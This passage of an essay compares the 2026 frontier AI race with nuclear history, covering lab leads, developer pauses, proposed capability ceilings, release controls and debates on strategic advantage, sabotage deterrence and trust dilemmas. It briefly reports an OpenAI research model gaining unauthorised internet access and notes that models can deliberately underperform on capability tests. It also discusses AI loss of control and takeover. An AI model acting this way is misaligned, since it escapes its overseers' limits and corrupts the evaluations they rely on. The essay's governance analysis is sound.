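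The leader's nearest rival is usually another American company. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1. Three weeks later Anthropic had a new record with Claude Fable 5.2. For the atomic bomb, a lead meant the time between the first programme's success and the next one's. Among AI developers, a lead in that sense now lasts weeks or a few months.

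Even a short lead can be useful to a company that has a plan for it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected partners instead of the public. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with similar abilities that appeared about five months later. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and never settled on a strategy for using that time. Anthropic had about a tenth of the time and a definite list of things to repair, though only the defenders it had chosen got the head start.

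### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lead is the measured lead plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower kept its model private.

If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for one, Anthropic's real lead was about 112 days rather than the 52 days between the releases. If Moonshot had its model for three months and Anthropic for one, Moonshot was about eight days ahead. Neither company publishes when it first had its model, so outsiders cannot be sure which was first.

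Safety work makes public models a less reliable guide to a company's progress, because a company that tests its models for longer, or decides not to release one, will look further behind than it is. OpenAI shelved its newest model in October after its own tests raised doubts about it, so a comparison of public models leaves it out. Competitors know one another's released models very well, since they can pay to use them, but have to guess about the rest. Before they had satellites, American intelligence agencies also had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they guessed too high.

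### One company pausing at a time

Developers began to talk openly about slowing down in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years and called on the major developers to slow down or temporarily pause. Staff at several companies then signed a letter asking for the means to control the pace of development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Anthropic endorsed the letter.

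Some readers in China were suspicious of Anthropic's appeal to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days earlier. Whether or not the timing meant anything, such an appeal is hard for a rival to believe when the sender gives up nothing by making it. Sakharov expected similar suspicion from Stalin's government, which he thought would have taken American restraint over the hydrogen bomb for a trick or a weakness.

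The pauses that followed did set OpenAI back. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good outputs. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its competitors did not pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October.

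On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year.

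A six-week delay may be a large part of one company's lead, but it postpones the technology by much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

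The simple model of equal programmes used earlier gives a similar answer. If one of n programmes stops, the combined effort falls by 1/n during the pause, which delays the first success by about 1/n of the pause's length. With five programmes, a complete 42-day stop by one of them would delay the first success by about eight days. Anthropic stopped much less than that, because it postponed one training run and carried on with research. If it lost a third of its usual progress, the delay would be just under three days. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, and Lifland emphasises the research that continued, but in the simple model the delay would have been short even if Anthropic had stopped completely.

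Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a new and significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days at first and said Anthropic would try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland expects this to achieve more.

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
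|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a single 42-day delay because it applies to every new model and slows how quickly each model can help build the next. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

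Anthropic used the time partly to protect its model weights, so counting days may undervalue what it did. Preventing one theft could preserve months of a lead, which would matter more to Anthropic's competition with China than two or three days would.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much more is necessary. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The disagreement depends mainly on how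 hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, American companies' lead might give them most of that time.

### A limit for everyone

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a common ceiling. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

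Pachocki suggests using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this number, called the loss, on private code kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under his proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

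A limit on perplexity applies to the result of pretraining no matter how efficiently a company trains its models, whereas a cap on training computation becomes less restrictive as methods improve.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two objections. One was that each company measures its loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. This matters a great deal because a difference in loss of 0.23 separates the first ChatGPT from a model that can do original mathematics. An outside body could solve the problem by testing every company's models on the same secret set of code, but it would need access to unreleased models. Kaplan suggests in his post that outside evaluators be placed inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI proposes no outside checks in its two essays.

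The other objection is more serious. Kaplan argued that if developers capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index, a difference that comes entirely from later training. The 1972 missile limits had the same weakness because they left out warheads. An agreement could also limit scores on capability tests, but companies can train for a test or deliberately do badly on it.

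A limit that only American companies accepted would not bind competitors who are only a few months behind. Goldstein and Salib argue that close competition should make the United States and China more willing to agree. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the rival starts ten miles away, might sensibly race. If both start ten miles away, they would do better to cancel the race.

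Anthropic argues the opposite, that talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead, and that a close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety. The history of 1946 favours Goldstein and Salib, because the American lead made the proposed handover so risky for the Soviet Union. Close rivals may have the most to gain from a deal, but Anthropic is probably right that a close race without one would be dangerous, because either side could fall behind by being careful.

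### Governments and releases

American intervention in 2026 mostly concerned model releases. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order but called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others). He also proposed letting the government block models that failed.

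On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, a stronger power that the government already had, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

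*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that restricting models like Mythos Preview was already pointless because freely available ones had closed the gap. This was premature, since a comparable open-weight model appeared only in September. A 19-day restriction in June could therefore still keep an ability out of most people's hands, but a year-long one could do so only if it also covered the open-weight models released in the meantime.

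On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Binding commitments would still cover only five of the twelve developers, because Nvidia took part mainly as a chip supplier.

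On 16 October China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use it over the internet. In November China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

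The draft controls exempt technology that is already public and include a promise of simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese companies could therefore probably keep publishing open-weight models that match American models from a few months earlier, even if Washington had ordered those American models off the market.

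## What writers on AI governance conclude from the cases together

Writers who compare these histories, mostly to work out what to do about AI, draw different lessons from the same cases. They disagree about how much advantage a lead gives, whether allied programmes should merge, whether rivals have to race, and whether nuclear history is a good guide.

### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI programme could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. He compared how long countries had stayed ahead in earlier strategic technologies, and Ord adapted part of the comparison.

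| | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb | ICBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 1959 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 1960 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 1968 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 1971 |
| Gap between first and second | 4 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Gap between first and last | 19 years | 16 years | 26 years |

The shorter gaps depend on what counts as success. The Soviet R-7 flew in 1957, before any American ICBM, so the missile dates evidently mark when missiles entered service. Dating the Soviet fusion bomb to 1955 would triple the American lead. Britain bought its missile, Polaris, from the United States.

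In these cases, nobody came to dominate the world with a lead of one to four years. But a lead of months in AI could be worth more if AI systems take over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

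The advantage grows quickly if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and the amount of research their AI systems can do doubles at regular intervals.

| Time to double | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

Nobody knows how short the doubling time could become, or how long that pace could last before the developers ran short of chips. A large advantage in research would also have to become a military one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a military advantage would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it prevented retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI might do this by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

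Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could be decisive even without such an explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, began from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument had four steps:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others could probably have conquered them. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910.
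2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and four months covers the same ground.
3. A company could build such a lead by using everyone's published ideas and keeping its own secret. It would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.
4. Leaks and pressure to make money would not speed up nearly as much as research, so the company could keep its secrets for long enough.

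Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

The first step assumes that better weapons guarantee control. In Afghanistan in 2001, American forces won the opening campaign within months against opponents whose heavy weapons dated mostly from the 1980s, but they lost the country twenty years later. Kokotajlo also overstated one figure, saying that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would be like 5 to 50 years. It would reach the 30-year mark only at 60 times the speed or more.

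Christiano objected that a company that refuses to sell its inventions has less money to spend on computers, and so falls behind competitors that do sell. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could support it for a few years, as Google had supported its loss-making AI laboratory DeepMind. AI companies have since avoided much of this choice by selling a model's answers while keeping its weights secret, although rivals can still train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation.

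In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had found a different mistake. He had mistaken a lead in ideas for a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains ten ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 300 secret ideas. If it adds ten a year that nobody else finds, going from 30 to 300 will take 27 years.

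A lead in time would survive if every programme made all its progress in secret. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Shared ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, which shortens the gap in time. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a several-year period would probably end up with a decisive lead.

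The twelve leading AI developers now share so many methods that it is hard for any one of them to get far ahead. It would be easier if the leaders published less and used their best models only for their own research. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and other means.

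The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that most technologies are races. His examples in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* are electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but all developed countries now have electricity and cars, and the balance of power between them did not change. Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. A country two years behind in AI would have somewhat worse AI, unless the leader's AI had started to improve itself very rapidly. In that case, Alexander expects the leader to lose control of it. On this view, people who consider AI an ordinary technology have little reason to insist on winning, and those who expect rapid self-improvement have strong reason to worry about safety first.

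This is a good reply to people who hold both views at once, but it is weaker as history because Alexander compares only countries that industrialised. Although no single country won the Industrial Revolution, many lost badly because they industrialised late. As Kokotajlo notes, a handful of technologically advanced countries divided up most of the world between them.

### One Western project or several

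In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, examines whether it would be wise to combine the West's programmes in this way, considering the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

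A single project would end the race between Western companies. Forethought thinks this would help less than it seems, because governments could restrain the companies through regulation, and competition also has benefits: rivals check one another's products for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Pooling chips would speed up the American effort, and a longer lead would give it more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But a merged project would be more bureaucratic and might try fewer ideas. China might also merge its own programmes, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the project as a race against China might find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

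The lead American developers would gain by pooling their compute depends heavily on China's response. As a rough calculation, suppose the six main American developers have equal amounts of compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. If they pooled it all for one model, they could immediately build what each would otherwise have built a year later. That is a large gain when leads last a few months, but it happens only once, and the six main Chinese developers would gain a year too if they did the same. The real companies are unequal and use some of their chips to serve customers, so the gain on each side would probably be smaller.

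Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help. But it would also attract more determined thieves, and might attract them sooner.

The Manhattan Project supports both sides on these points. Ord thinks the merger of the British and American bomb programmes was so useful that similar mergers may help in future races. Yet the same merger brought Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, to Los Alamos. Starting separately had also helped, because the British found a mistake in the American idea of a uranium bomb before the merger. A merged AI project would have to keep separate teams to preserve such independent checks.

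Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it would not have to sell its best models to stay in business. A small group might use those models to seize permanent control of the country. The government could limit the project's lobbying or let other companies sell services based on its models. But a powerful project could persuade or force the government to drop these policies, whereas competition does not rely on anyone keeping a promise.

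The history of the bomb gives some support to this worry. Ord describes how Vannevar Bush, at President Roosevelt's wish, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender on fully stated terms. The petition went through an official who opposed it and never reached the president. General Groves then dismissed many of the signatories. An AI researcher with similar concerns today could at least take them to a competitor.

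Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure and thinks nobody should be confident of the opposite. It would rather work on measures that help however many projects there are. That approach is sensible for security and safety research, but it is less useful to a government that has to decide whether to merge the programmes, since any choice will make some risks worse.

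### Deterrence by sabotage

A merged project would also be an obvious target for sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would not stand by while the United States built superintelligence in a desert compound visible to satellites. China would have reason to sabotage the project because it would be at the Americans' mercy if they kept control of the superintelligence, and in danger along with everyone else if they lost control. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project.

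Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it. They expect a worried government to spy first, then turn to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. After that it could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, and finally bomb the centres. A country that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance.

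Data centres would be difficult to defend against sabotage. The paper estimates that burying the largest ones would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues even want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, make clear which actions would provoke which response, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

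MAIM requires harder judgements than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to strike first, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is to superintelligence. An overestimate like the missile gap could lead to an attack on a company training an ordinary commercial model. Inspections would reduce this danger, but inspectors would have to distinguish a dangerous training run from routine work in the same building.

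The paper also recommends sabotage that leaves few traces and could pass for an ordinary failure, since training runs often go wrong anyway. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not be deterred by it. To address this, the paper proposes that each side's readiness to attack should be common knowledge, even if particular attacks are not.

Having several programmes makes sabotage less reliable. If a country has six programmes, and an attacker has an independent 80% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all six is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Merging them would raise that chance to 80%, unless the merged programme was much better protected. A government worried about sabotage therefore has a reason to keep its programmes separate.

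Past cases offer little evidence that sabotage deters anyone. Allied attacks on the Norwegian heavy-water plant delayed German reactor work but did not persuade Germany to abandon it. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States considered crippling China's bomb programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence would threaten the United States with permanent defeat, whereas a Chinese bomb did not.

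### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman start from the same danger but think that rivals could agree not to race. They grant the assumptions of people who favour racing. One of these people, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". If that is true, they argue, racing exposes a country to three dangers: a rival may start a war to stop it, it may lose control of an AI strong enough to defeat armies, and even if it keeps control, the few people in charge could overthrow its democracy.

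These dangers change the type of game the two countries are playing. People often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. The table below gives the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's payoffs are symmetrical.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
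| US races | 12 | 1 |

Racing gives the United States a payoff of 12 instead of 10 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1, although both could have had 10 by holding back.

Katzke and Futerman think the gain from racing alone is much smaller, because the winner may start a war, lose control of its AI or become a dictatorship. With their estimates of the payoffs, the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

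| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 2 | 1 |

The United States should now race only if it expects China to race. The outcome is stable if both countries hold back or if both race. Both would prefer that neither race, but for that to happen, each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back.

Let p be the chance that China holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if 10p is greater than 1 + p, so the United States needs to think the chance that China holds back is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

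But that low figure depends on the illustrative values they chose for racing alone and for being left behind. They put being left behind only one point below a race between both countries.

| Value of racing alone | Value of being left behind | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 9 | −20 | 95% |

All four are trust dilemmas, but in the last one almost any doubt about the rival would justify racing. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state regards being at an enemy's mercy as one of the worst outcomes. Their low figure is therefore plausible only if a race between the two countries would be nearly as bad.

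They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would change its decision, and so would evidence that the risk of losing control was above 20%. Safety research could therefore help to prevent a race if it showed governments that the danger is large, but a finding that the danger is small would remove a reason to hold back.

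Each government also has to believe that the other sees the danger. Trust would not have been enough in 1946 if Stalin preferred that both countries have the bomb rather than neither. Today the people who run AI programmes disagree widely about how dangerous superintelligence is, so some may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman argue that checking an agreement should be feasible because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres that differ from those for civilian AI. The need for very large data centres holds for now, though they accept that it could change if developers learn to spread training over many small sites. The difference from civilian data centres is doubtful, since companies train their best models and serve ordinary customers with the same kinds of chips. More recently, Kokotajlo and several co-authors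 have proposed dealing with this problem through openness. Under their plan, "AI 2040", as Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would tell each other a great deal about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a treaty without verification "toothless" and argues that countries will break their promises unless someone threatens force. Katzke and Futerman reply that the prospect of war may be enough to enforce a treaty. Both arguments depend on each country fearing what the other would do to stop it.

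### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

Much of this debate relies on ideas from the Cold War. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become dominant. In February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

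Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of AI companies, who can decide alone to release a powerful model. She thinks the comparison is useful here as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when some of its many users misuse it. Nuclear policy has never had to deal with anything like a public release. People who think of AI as a bomb may therefore pay too much attention to who builds it first and too little to who can use it afterwards.

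Hatz lists further differences that critics have raised. AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, is developed in large part by private companies, and is changing fast and unpredictably. People also disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts all this but concludes from the 43 works in the review that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not very similar. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It can give reason to think a policy is likely to fail. It can also make ambitious proposals respectable, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

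Jeffrey Ding's study of when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China shows how a comparison can help with a specific problem. Simple devices were easier to share than complex ones, which required more trust because sharing them involved close cooperation and revealed sensitive information. An American AI company that wanted to share safety methods with a Chinese one would probably face the same difficulty, even though AI models are very different from warheads.

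Hatz's review is not a fair test of whether the analogy does more good than harm. It included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it left out writers who considered the analogy and rejected it without proposing a policy. Its standard is also very easy to meet, since every comparison succeeds if a policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would transfer to AI. And a comparison that widens the range of options can make a bad option seem respectable. The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, for example, came from the same history as the proposals for international control.

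Ord advises treating the history of the bomb as an account of another traveller's journey "in a nearby land", not as a map. Anyone who relies on one case may mistake its chance features for general rules, so Ord suggests studying others, including radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome. AI might also develop more like semiconductors, through many small improvements by many companies, with no single moment of success.

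### Matching the comparison to the kind of AI

Vermeer suggests a more practical way to use several histories, which is to choose the one that fits the AI in question. The RAND study compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

| Kind of AI | Suggested model |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that others can monitor | Nuclear technology |
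| Very dangerous but easy to obtain | Genetic engineering |
| Low risk | The internet |

This is better than asking whether AI as a whole is like the bomb. But an ability can move from one row to another within months, as finding software flaws did when an open-weight model caught up with Claude Mythos Preview. An agency controlling such models through data centres would have had to change its approach almost as soon as it started.

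The conditions under which Sandberg thinks bans can work lead to a similar division.

| Condition that helps a ban | Training a leading model | Using released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Large, costly and visible infrastructure | Yes | No, for many models |
| Few people want it | No | No |
| A single point of decision and enforcement | No, but only about a dozen leading developers | No |

Training AI fully meets one condition and comes closer than using AI does to meeting another. But unlike human cloning, training is in great demand. Sandberg's example of a control that had some success despite high demand is a 2006 US rule that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. People could get round the rule, but it prevented a large market aimed at Americans from growing. Controls on AI chips similarly act on a few suppliers instead of many users.

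Sandberg notes that bans affect research and business more than they affect the technology itself, because scientists and companies usually obey the law. Bans on recreational drugs drastically reduced research into their use, while people kept making and taking them. A badly designed ban on AI could likewise stop outside researchers from studying dangerous models that criminals still use. A limit on large training runs would avoid much of this problem, since it would apply mainly to a few big companies.

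None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. He therefore favours differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it, so that the protection arrives first. A ban can then be useful even if it only delays the spread of a dangerous technology. But someone has to build the protection during the delay, which for AI may last only a few months.
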